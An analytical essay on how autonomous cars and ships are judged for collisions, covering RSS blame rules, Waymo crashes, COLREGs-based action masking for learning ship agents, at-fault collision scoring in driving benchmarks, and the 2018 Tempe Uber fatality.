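Early on a Sunday morning, a car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and struck the front left of a driverless Waymo taxi carrying passengers. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, summarizes Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. The taxi's automated driving system was engaged. The pedestrian was seriously injured, one rider went to hospital with an alleged moderate injury, and a second rider alleged a minor one.

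Other accounts differ only slightly from this one. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) cites a police spokesperson who said that a woman was critically injured and four other people complained of pain. Waymo told the station that the pedestrian had been pushing a cart across the street. The cause was still under investigation. MyNewsLA's *Woman Critically Injured in Crash Involving Waymo Vehicle* (2026) reports, citing the fire department, that its crews took two people to hospital.

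On a two-way street, oncoming cars routinely come closer than the RSS safe distance along the road. Only the gap to the side keeps them safe, and it depends on both drivers staying on their own side of the line. According to Waymo, the other car swerved across the line. The side gap would then have become unsafe last, so the Waymo's basic proper response would have been to keep going straight, while the other driver was responsible for correcting the swerve and did not.

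The fifth rule applies only if the Waymo could have avoided the collision. The published accounts don't establish whether it could, because they omit the vehicles' speeds, how long the Waymo had to react, and whether it braked or steered. They also contain no sign that the Waymo broke a traffic rule. If it didn't, a reward built from traffic rules would score this trip the same as an uneventful one, even though both of its riders reported injuries.

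### A collision with nobody to blame

In the Los Angeles crash, one party broke a specific rule. Under RSS, a collision can also occur without either party being responsible, for instance when something blocks the view.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a vehicle to allow for hidden road users, but let it rule out "unreasonable situations". In these, the hidden party is moving unreasonably fast, or the situation could only have arisen because somebody broke the rules earlier. They reject the more cautious assumption that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed, because a car could then never pull out past the corner of a building.

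In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of a broken rule, the ego vehicle follows another car on a motorway at a safe distance. At the last moment that car swerves, revealing a stationary vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle must stop or swerve if it can, but if it has too little room to brake and there is a car alongside, it hits the stationary vehicle from behind. They hold that the ego vehicle is not responsible, because it could assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The car that swerved did break the rules, but it hit nothing, and they find it unclear whether it can be blamed for a crash between two other vehicles. The theorem still holds, since the crash could not have happened if the swerving car had complied.

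They defend the assumption by pointing to how people drive. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers commonly follow much closer than that. But the number of collisions with nobody to blame depends on the parameters chosen. With Hasuo's values, the ego vehicle would be 70 metres behind the swerving car, and emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 65 metres. With R_G1's braking figures in the RSS formula, the gap would be about 13 metres, and the ego vehicle would hit the stationary car at close to 100 km/h.

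The assumption about speed matters more in towns. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car passing a parked bus need not slow down very much, because it may assume that nothing hidden behind the bus will cut across its path. They treat a pedestrian behind a parked car the same way. This assumption mostly holds for adults, but small children do run out from between parked cars.

RSS can accommodate this, because the speed that a vehicle must assume for hidden road users can vary with the place. A regulator could set a higher assumed speed outside a school, and a compliant vehicle would have to slow down there. But to choose that speed sensibly, the regulator would have to estimate the risk once for the whole street, instead of the vehicle estimating it continuously.

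### How far the defence reaches

The case for drawing the line at blame is that no vehicle can prevent every collision, even by standing still. In June 2026, an SUV hit a Waymo from behind at high speed while it was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Machine Record also describes a September collision in Los Angeles, where a Waymo began to slow for an SUV that was crossing three lanes against the traffic, but the SUV still hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. Both descriptions come from Waymo, but it is hard to think of a reasonable rule that would have let either Waymo avoid the collision.

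A boundary based on blame also has practical advantages. Drivers can plan around a vehicle whose duties they know, while an overly timid one confuses them and holds up traffic. Hasuo adds that manufacturers' liability currently has no clear limit, which may deter them from deploying automated vehicles at all.

These points show that some collisions have to be excused, and I think they show it conclusively.

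They do not show that a collision should be excused exactly when somebody else is to blame. Researchers can test whether the vehicle could have prevented a crash, which is a separate question from blame. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a replay in which the other vehicle moves as before, while a reference driver controls the speed of the struck vehicle along its original path. If the replay ends without a collision, the crash was preventable. The method undercounts preventable crashes because steering might have prevented some that braking did not.

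RSS can also assign blame to the wrong behaviour. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that its verdicts are questionable when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response that RSS defines. A vehicle trained to avoid blame would learn not to help in such cases.

The parking-lot argument is weakest against precautions that cause little delay. A car that passes a row of parked vans at 45 km/h and one that passes at 30 km/h may both be blameless under RSS, but the slower car is much less likely to kill a child who runs out. Driving at the lower speed on that one street would add a few seconds to the trip and would not bring traffic to a halt. RSS permits this precaution, because in Mobileye's design it only limits what the driving software may do, and a separate reward guides the choice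 among the permitted actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that this reward might cover speed, route, comfort and position relative to other cars. A designer could add a measure of risk to the reward without changing the proof.

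## Ships trained on formalized collision rules

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) tests a combination of hard limits and a reward, much like Mobileye's, on simulated ships. It compares an agent (the software that learns) limited to rule-compliant actions with agents that could take any action and learned from rewards. The restricted agent never broke a rule or collided, while the others did both, even after training. The experiment is two years old and covers only encounters between two ships, but the paper reports collision and violation rates, which the motorway experiment with R_G1 lacks.

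### The encounter rules

The traffic rules at sea come from a 1972 treaty, the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. They deal with pairs of ships on a collision course. A give-way vessel must change course clearly enough for the other ship to notice. A stand-on vessel has priority and must hold its course and speed. For ships under engine power on the open sea, there are three kinds of encounter:

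- **Crossing.** The ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way by turning to starboard.
- **Head-on.** Both ships give way by turning to starboard.
- **Overtaking.** The overtaking ship gives way, to either side.

Krasowski and Althoff wrote each of these as a temporal-logic formula. With shortened labels and their parameter values, the crossing rule is:

G( lasting_crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s] turn_to_starboard ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_course )

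F means "at some point within this time". If a crossing encounter lasts for a minute, the give-way vessel must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds of the encounter's start, and must be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds after the start. Two ships are on a collision course if they would pass less than about two ship's lengths apart within the next seven minutes at their present courses and speeds. The rule therefore requires the vessel to leave the collision course as well as turn, whereas R_G1 sets no such requirement in the seconds after a cut-in.

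The stand-on rule forbids turning by more than 10 degrees. An emergency rule overrides all the others and requires a last-minute manoeuvre when a collision becomes likely, whichever ship has priority. The rule on safe speed has no effect, because Krasowski and Althoff reduce it to a maximum speed that the simulated ship cannot exceed.

### From predictions to permitted actions

A statechart, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them, tracks which rule applies. It has one state for open water with no encounter, one for standing on, three for giving way and one for emergencies.

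The system detects emergencies using set-based prediction. It computes every position that the other ship could reach in the next three minutes with a speed of up to 10 m/s and an acceleration of up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. By the end of that time, the other ship could be up to 730 metres from where a steady course would have taken it. The emergency state begins if any of these positions overlaps with the ego vessel's position at the same moment, assuming the ego vessel holds its course and speed.

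In a give-way encounter, the system assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed. It simulates turns of at least 20 degrees for 40 seconds each. It approves a manoeuvre if its own ship stays outside a safety margin around the other hull throughout and is no longer on a collision course at the end. If none passes, it extends the manoeuvres in 40-second steps, up to 200 seconds.

The state then determines what the agent may do:

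- **No encounter:** any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates.
- **Standing on:** hold course and speed.
- **Giving way:** any turn that begins an approved manoeuvre, and then the rest of that manoeuvre.
- **Emergency:** a single action, which hands the ship to a separate emergency controller.

Action masking enforces this list. A learning agent normally assigns a probability to every action and draws one according to those probabilities. The mask removes the forbidden actions before the draw, so the agent complies even before it has learned anything. Krasowski and Althoff prove that an agent restricted this way satisfies all the formalized rules. They had to tune the time limits by hand so that the rules can always be satisfied, but leave a proof of that to future work.

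### Rewards compared with masking

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters and set aside 600 of them for testing. The ego vessel was a 175-metre container ship, and the other ship followed a nearly straight path without reacting. They trained three kinds of agent, with ten copies of each:

- The **baseline** agent earned a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding, among other terms.
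- The **rule-reward** agent also received a penalty meant to encourage compliance with the COLREGs.
- The **masked** agent had the same reward as the rule-reward agent, plus the mask.

During training, the two unmasked agents collided in about 5% of runs from beginning to end, and their rule violations declined only slightly. The test encounters gave these results:

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run | Steps under emergency control |
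|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Masked | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |
| Baseline, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule-reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |

In the violation count, each ten-second step that a stand-on vessel spends off course has the same weight as a whole encounter in which the ship fails to give way.

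The compliance penalty cut collisions by less than a tenth and violations by about 15%. The mask eliminated both, but it lowered goal-reaching by about four percentage points and made trips about a fifth longer. Adding the mask only after training roughly halved goal-reaching, probably because it steered the agents into situations they had seldom explored. At least for encounters this difficult, an engineer can't simply train an agent without the rules and add them afterward.

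The agents also faced 49 encounters taken from ship-tracking data off the US coast. The baseline and rule-reward agents each collided in 0.41% of these runs, or two in 490. The masked agent had no collisions, but a difference of two is too small to show much.

The comparison is less fair to rule-based rewards than it looks, because the compliance penalty was based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed of approach, not on the formalized rules. The penalty was therefore more like a crude measure of danger. Krasowski and Althoff chose it because it represented the state of the art in 2024.

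In the later paper *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, used the formalized rules themselves in training, penalizing each violation of the three give-way rules. The penalty comes three and a half minutes late because it takes that long to establish whether the ship has turned and cleared the other one. An agent trained this way on random encounters complied in 95.7% of test runs, but in most of those runs no give-way rule applied, so it complied by default. Where a rule did apply, compliance was 78.3%.

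Müller and colleagues then trained agents on encounters that an optimization program had generated to make them fail, with the other ship still obeying its own rules. This raised compliance to about 90% where a rule applied. On the difficult encounters, compliance was about 72%, compared with 36% for the agent trained on random ones. But the agents reached the goal in only about 45% of ordinary runs, down from 75%. A reward built from the formalized rules evidently can teach compliance, but not reliably, and Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard such as a mask where compliance must be guaranteed.

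### Where the zero collision rate comes from

The masked agent is proven to comply with the rules, but its zero collision rate is only a test result. Krasowski and Althoff did not measure how much the encounter rules and the emergency controller each contributed to that result. Doing so would require testing one agent masked by the encounter rules alone and another with only the emergency controller.

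The set-up suggests that the emergency controller was responsible for much of the collision avoidance. The other ship never gave way. Whenever the ego vessel was the stand-on vessel, its mask allowed it only to carry on, so the two ships stayed on a collision course until the emergency state began. In those encounters, obeying the stand-on rule did nothing to prevent a collision. The controller was in charge for only about 40 seconds of an average trip, but those seconds may have been decisive.

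The controller's behaviour is also hard to call rule-following. It normally steers behind the other ship's stern. If the ships are nearly head-on, it first turns by 90 degrees, and if the other ship is approaching from well behind, it may accelerate instead. It can accelerate five times as hard as the agent in normal operation. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they cannot verify that its manoeuvre minimizes the risk of collision, because the COLREGs do not define one that does. The controller's design comes from engineering judgement about danger, and the proof takes it as given.

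In give-way encounters the rules account for more of the success, but they include a collision check that assumes the other ship will hold its course, and the simulated ship held its course almost exactly. The agent also received the other ship's position and speed without error, and no test included a third ship or an obstacle. The tests show that the system copes with a ship that passively ignores its duty to give way, but not how it copes with one that turns the wrong way at the last moment.

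Researchers have since begun to relax these assumptions. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) introduces simulated ships that react to others as the COLREGs require. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses model ships in waves to check for encounters that call for evasive action. Because a ship's future position is uncertain, it computes a range of robustness values for each condition instead of a single value.

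### Rules 2 and 17

The emergency rule has a basis in the treaty. Rule 17 of the COLREGs sets out the stand-on vessel's duties in three stages:

1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It *may* manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action, in the wording given by Nautical Know How's *Rule 17*.
3. It *must* take whatever action will best help to avoid a collision once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent one alone. FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces this clause from the near-identical US rules.

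Rule 17 closely resembles the fifth rule of RSS, which requires a vehicle to avoid a collision after someone else has failed to respond properly, but it adds a stage in which acting is optional.

Krasowski and Althoff's emergency rule merges the second and third stages and loses a restriction from the second. In a crossing encounter, a ship that acts during the second stage should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port (left) for a ship on its port side. The give-way vessel is supposed to turn to starboard, and if it finally does, the two could turn into each other's path. Yet steering behind the stern of a ship crossing from the left generally means turning to port. The simulated ship never made a late turn, so the tests could not show whether this matters.

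Under Rule 2, as given in the Irish Statute Book, nothing in the rules excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew from neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the particular situation. The second half adds that special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A master therefore cannot defend a collision merely by showing that the ship followed the encounter rules.

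The emergency rule captures some of the second half of Rule 2 and very little of the first. Suppose a ship's crew notices that a vessel several miles away keeps changing course for no obvious reason. Good seamanship might mean slowing down or keeping well clear, even though no encounter has begun. In the statechart, no rule applies yet, so the masked agent's actions are unrestricted.

The encounter rules still matter. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported ship collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. A machine that reliably obeyed the COLREGs would probably prevent many collisions.

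Road codes have residual duties too, such as the German ban on endangering others and the duty to give up priority when the situation calls for it. The main difference is when the party with priority may act. A driver can usually slow down early if a car on a side road looks unlikely to stop, but a stand-on vessel must at first keep its course and speed because the other ship is planning around it. The COLREGs therefore have to specify when that obligation ends, and an engineer can at least approximate that point in software, whereas the general duty of care on roads doesn't define one.

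### When full compliance is impossible

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The code requires these ships to be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026) and to comply with the COLREGs (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, 2026). It is not yet mandatory (NUS Centre for International Law, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*).

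With three ships, compliance may be impossible. A ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also turn if a third ship is crossing from its starboard side. The COLREGs define duties only between pairs of ships and do not specify which duty to break, which is why Krasowski and Althoff limited their experiment to two ships.

Lercher and colleagues, who again include Krasowski and Althoff, use Rules 2 and 17 to rank avoiding a collision above every encounter rule. They leave the give-way and stand-on duties unranked, as the treaty does. They score a collision by the ships' relative speed, so a slow bump counts as less severe than a fast impact, but the score doesn't account for how probable the collision is.

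The method produced no collisions in seven simulated encounters, but in all five encounters with three or four ships, at least one ship broke an encounter rule. In one of them, three ships converge in a triangle, and each must give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turn to starboard, which avoids a collision but violates the stand-on rule, so a reward that only counted violations would penalize every ship for turning.

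## Benchmarks that count only at-fault collisions

Krasowski and Althoff counted every collision in their ship experiment, whichever vessel had priority. The best-known benchmarks for car planners use a few geometric tests to decide whether the ego vehicle was at fault in each collision, and count only the collisions where it was. Researchers rank planners by these scores, and some planners use similar formulas to choose their next move, so the definition of fault can affect both how a planner ranks and how it drives.

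### The fault multiplier in nuPlan

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which is based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the benchmark's closed-loop tests, the planner steers the simulated car in place of the human driver. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements exactly (log replay) or use a simple car-following model to brake for whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements.

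Each scenario gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the product of four multipliers and a weighted average. The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress. The average combines time-to-collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). Speeding throughout a scenario therefore lowers the score by at most 0.25, whereas one at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person reduces it to 0. Hitting an object such as a traffic cone can halve the score.

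The ego vehicle is at fault in three situations:

- It hits something stationary.
- Its front hits a moving road user.
- Another road user and the side of the ego vehicle touch while the ego vehicle is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

The multiplier excludes other collisions, mainly those where a vehicle rear-ends the ego vehicle or hits it while it is stopped. The main reason is that a replayed car cannot brake in response to the ego vehicle. If the planner drives more slowly than the human did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle.

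None of these tests depends on who broke a traffic rule. In the earlier example of a car that cuts in 8 metres ahead, an ego vehicle that holds its speed satisfies R_G1 but still scores zero in nuPlan, because its front hits a moving car. This stricter standard matters in practice. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested planners at the automated-driving company Motional on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios. The four best planners each had about 0.01 at-fault collisions per simulation, but between 0.16 and 0.34 on a subset of 134 difficult cut-ins.

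Judging fault by geometry can also penalize the ego vehicle for another driver's violation. If the ego vehicle crosses a junction on green and a driver who has run a red light hits its side, nuPlan counts the collision against the ego vehicle.

### The same multiplier in NAVSIM

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, tests planners that work directly from camera images. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds, and a simulated controller drives the car along it. The formula for the second version, as *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives it, is

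EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

NC stands for "no at-fault collisions". The other multipliers are compliance with the drivable area (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The average covers progress (EP), time-to-collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort measures (HC and EC). The traffic-light multiplier is new, and the score no longer includes the speed limit.

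*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two stages. The planner first plans from the recorded scene, then from about twelve synthetic views near the point where the first stage ended. The final score is the product of the two stages' results, so a planner also has to cope with positions it did not choose.

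According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), NAVSIM v2 also has a filter that cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. This is a sensible protection against errors in the map or the labels, but it also means that a planner is not penalised for copying a human's illegal manoeuvre.

*Latent-WAM* (2026) reports that the HUGSIM simulator also multiplies its score by NC. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents an open-source version of the NAVSIM score. This version counts a vehicle as stopped below 0.05 m/s and an object as "behind" beyond an angle of 150 degrees. Its time-to-collision term uses the same angle, so a car closing in from behind probably doesn't lower that term either.

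### Fault by category

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, set out a full classification for their benchmark, BehaviorBench:

| Situation at contact | Ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) | No |
| Other road user is stationary | Yes |
| Other road user is behind | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| Other road user is ahead and the gap is closing | Yes |
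| Any other side contact | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

The ego vehicle counts as changing lanes only if it overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres, which avoids false blame on narrow or curved roads.

The rule in the last row is closer to a duty to protect than a test of fault. It gives a planner a reason to keep clear of a person who steps out carelessly, and such a collision usually does much more harm than a minor one between cars. Taken literally, though, the rule also counts a collision against a stopped car when a cyclist rides into it. Pedestrians and cyclists in BehaviorBench repeat their recorded movements, so the rule will count some collisions that a real person would have avoided by stopping or going around the car.

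An at-fault collision reduces the scenario score to zero. A collision that is someone else's fault seems to do the same, because any collision ends the run and a run that ends before the ego vehicle reaches its goal also scores zero. How a benchmark treats excused collisions can therefore depend on when the simulation stops. In this case, the fault categories matter for the collision rates that Distelzweig and colleagues report, but apparently much less for the total score.

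A planner's at-fault collision rate also depends on the other drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. Its at-fault collision rate was near zero when the other vehicles were copies of itself and about ten times higher when they followed the simple car-following model. The planner and the definition of fault were the same in both tests, so the at-fault rate does not fully isolate the planner's own contribution.

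Some planners use this scoring to choose what to do. PDM, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, generates 15 candidate trajectories, scores each for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the highest-scoring one. Distelzweig and colleagues combine it with a learned policy that takes over when all 15 score zero. Their system simulates the policy's preferred actions for one second and ranks them with the BehaviorBench formula, whose collision term counts only at-fault collisions.

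### How many excused collisions are artefacts?

A simulator artefact is a collision that occurs only because the simulated traffic behaves unrealistically. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many excused collisions disappear when other vehicles can react. They tested four planners that drive from sensor data, using 55 scenes reconstructed from real recordings, each with three starting conditions. Each planner drove every scene under log replay and again with reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, a recorded car follows its original path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes. Four runs failed, leaving 656 pairs of episodes of up to 12 seconds each.

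Their fault rule is simpler than nuPlan's. The ego vehicle is at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision:

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
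| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Not-at-fault collisions fell by 0.28 per episode (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.38). Of the 200 not-at-fault vehicle collisions under replay, 98% were rear-end. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of them, so sudden stops were rarely the cause. In a typical case, the planner drives more slowly than the human did, and the replayed car behind it doesn't slow down. With reactive traffic, the same car brakes and avoids the collision.

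This is strong evidence that counting every collision under log replay would mislead. It would also penalize careful driving. A planner that slowed from 45 to 30 km/h beside a row of parked vans could be hit from behind by a car replaying a faster human's drive. Excusing that collision avoids the penalty.

Li and colleagues have weaker evidence for their further claim that replay under-counts the collisions the planner causes. At-fault collisions rose by 0.04 per episode, but the confidence interval, −0.02 to 0.10, includes zero. The reactive condition also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the ego vehicle, which gives the planner more vehicles to collide with. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic happened while the simulated images met the study's standard for reliability, so poor images may have contributed to some of the rest.

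### Equal fault scores, different collision counts

Tomov and colleagues report front and rear collisions separately, which makes it possible to see what a fault score leaves out. They ran two of their planners, DriveIRL-Safe and TreeIRL, through 717 detailed simulations of difficult situations from Las Vegas, with replayed traffic. The collision counts below are the published rates multiplied by 717, so they are approximate:

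| | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions per simulation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rear collisions per simulation | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Front collisions in total | 22 | 22 |
| Rear collisions in total | 201 | 136 |
| Front and rear together | 223 | 158 |

Suppose a benchmark counts front collisions as at fault and excuses rear ones, and each planner averages 0.9 on the other terms in runs without a front collision. Both planners then score 0.97 × 0.9 ≈ 0.87, although DriveIRL-Safe had about 65 more collisions.

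The relevance of those 65 collisions to safety is harder to judge. Tomov and colleagues treat rear collisions under replay as a sign of slow driving. Their tests on public roads partly support this, since test staff noted slow driving once every 2.8 miles with DriveIRL-Safe and once every 134 miles with TreeIRL. But a third planner, plain DriveIRL, had the fewest rear collisions and still drew a complaint about slowness every 5.9 miles. DriveIRL-Safe also tended to brake too early and too abruptly. Abrupt braking raises the risk of a real rear-end collision, unlike driving a little below the speed of traffic, and a score that drops every rear collision cannot distinguish abrupt braking from slow driving.

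The same difficulty affects training. Tomov and colleagues note that a planner trained among replayed cars can learn to be too cautious about rear collisions, while one trained among simple reactive cars can learn to ignore them. Leaving rear collisions out of the reward removes the excessive caution but creates the second problem. Apart from comfort, nothing in the reward then encourages the planner to brake more gently when someone is following too closely.

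### Testing with people who step out

Li and colleagues' crossing tests instead vary how much time the planner has to react, and do not depend on who caused the conflict. A simulated pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, or a rider at 4 m/s, enters the ego vehicle's lane when the vehicle is between half a second and six seconds away. The researchers used only scenes that the planner drove safely when nobody crossed, so a collision can be traced to the crossing.

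UniAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion hit people only at the two shortest of nine time margins. VAD hit half of those who entered two seconds ahead of the car, and some who entered as much as four seconds ahead. At 36 km/h, the car travels 20 metres in two seconds. The simulated car can brake at 8 m/s² and updates its plan every quarter of a second, so it could stop in roughly 9 metres. Most of VAD's collisions at that margin were therefore probably avoidable, even if the pedestrian was careless.

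The samples are small. UniAD and VAD each drove 72 crossings in four scenes, and GaussianFusion drove only 27. The result does not seem to depend on the model of pedestrian behaviour, however, because crossings that followed a fixed script produced broadly similar collision rates. A planner's results at each time margin are also more informative than a single verdict on fault, because a collision with a margin of half a second may be beyond any planner's control, while one with a margin of four seconds suggests a serious weakness.

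### Crashes that other drivers start

Reactive traffic removes most of the artefacts, but only 9 of the 656 reactive episodes contained a collision that was not the planner's fault, because the simulated drivers behind the planner's car nearly always brake in time. They also never change lanes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether this traffic resembles real driving, and it clearly differs in one respect, because real drivers sometimes fail to brake.

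The three Waymo crashes of 2026 described earlier all began with another driver's error, at least on Waymo's account. Under the BehaviorBench categories, they would nevertheless get different verdicts:

- **Scottsdale, June (hit from behind).** The Waymo was stationary, so it is not at fault.
- **Los Angeles, July (struck at the front left).** If the Waymo was moving and the other car was within the 60-degree cone that counts as "ahead", the Waymo is at fault.
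- **Los Angeles, September (hit head-on while slowing).** Unless the Waymo had already stopped, it is at fault.

Under RSS, the other driver would bear the initial blame in all three. The benchmark categories work well for the collisions that log replay produces in large numbers, which are nearly all from behind, but they don't reliably identify who is responsible for a head-on crash. A planner can therefore be blamed for a crash it could not have prevented, or excused for one it could have.

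Three crashes chosen as illustrations cannot show what share of real crashes other people cause. That share would also be an awkward measure of safety, because it rises as a vehicle causes fewer crashes itself. If a fleet causes 50 of its crashes and other people cause another 50, and better software cuts the fleet's number to 10, other people's share rises from 50% to 83% even though they cause as many crashes as before. As a planner improves on the at-fault measure, the measure leaves out a larger share of its remaining collisions.

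Excusing collisions is therefore easiest to justify under log replay, where AETHER shows that most of the excused collisions are artefacts. It is much harder to justify with reactive traffic, where so few remain that a benchmark could count them all without obscuring the planner's own errors. Researchers could then add drivers who brake late or cross the centre line, as the crossing tests add pedestrians, and score the planner on how many of the resulting collisions it avoids. In the meantime, reporting the total number of collisions beside the at-fault number, as Tomov and colleagues nearly do, would take almost no extra work.

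## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: hazards the rules did not describe

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's automated test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, describes them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and in two more a passing pedestrian vandalized it. In another, the test vehicle hit a bent bollard. In the last, a human operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one.

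A benchmark that counts only at-fault collisions would have given this record a good score. Then, on the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk.

### The collision in Tempe

The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling just under the 45 mph limit on a road lit by streetlights. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the nearest one was about 115 metres away. Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law. A test of her blood found methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB said strongly indicates impairment.

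The Volvo's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her from then on, but its classification of her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
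| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car towards where she was heading. The car had slowed slightly, but only for a planned turn at the next junction, and it hit her at 39 mph.

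Up to that moment, the Volvo was in its own lane and below the speed limit. It had the right of way because Arizona requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. A reward based on those rules would not have penalized the car's driving up to that point.

### When a traffic rule becomes a prediction

Uber's software predicted an object's path based partly on its class and recent movements. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she walked across the road.

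The software also assigned a crossing goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, so its predictions relied on people following the rules about where to cross. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

It is not entirely clear how much this assumption contributed to the crash. The software could use a person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to her being away from a crosswalk, but its later analysis treats classification and prediction as separate limitations. If they were separate, adding a jaywalking goal alone would not have saved her, because the software would have assigned that goal only to objects it recognized as pedestrians.

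In the seconds before the crash, the software mispredicted Herzberg's path because of a different assumption, that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. This assumption also treats a traffic rule as a prediction. The prediction is usually good, but the software should have abandoned it when the evidence showed an object moving steadily sideways. Instead, it kept discarding that evidence.

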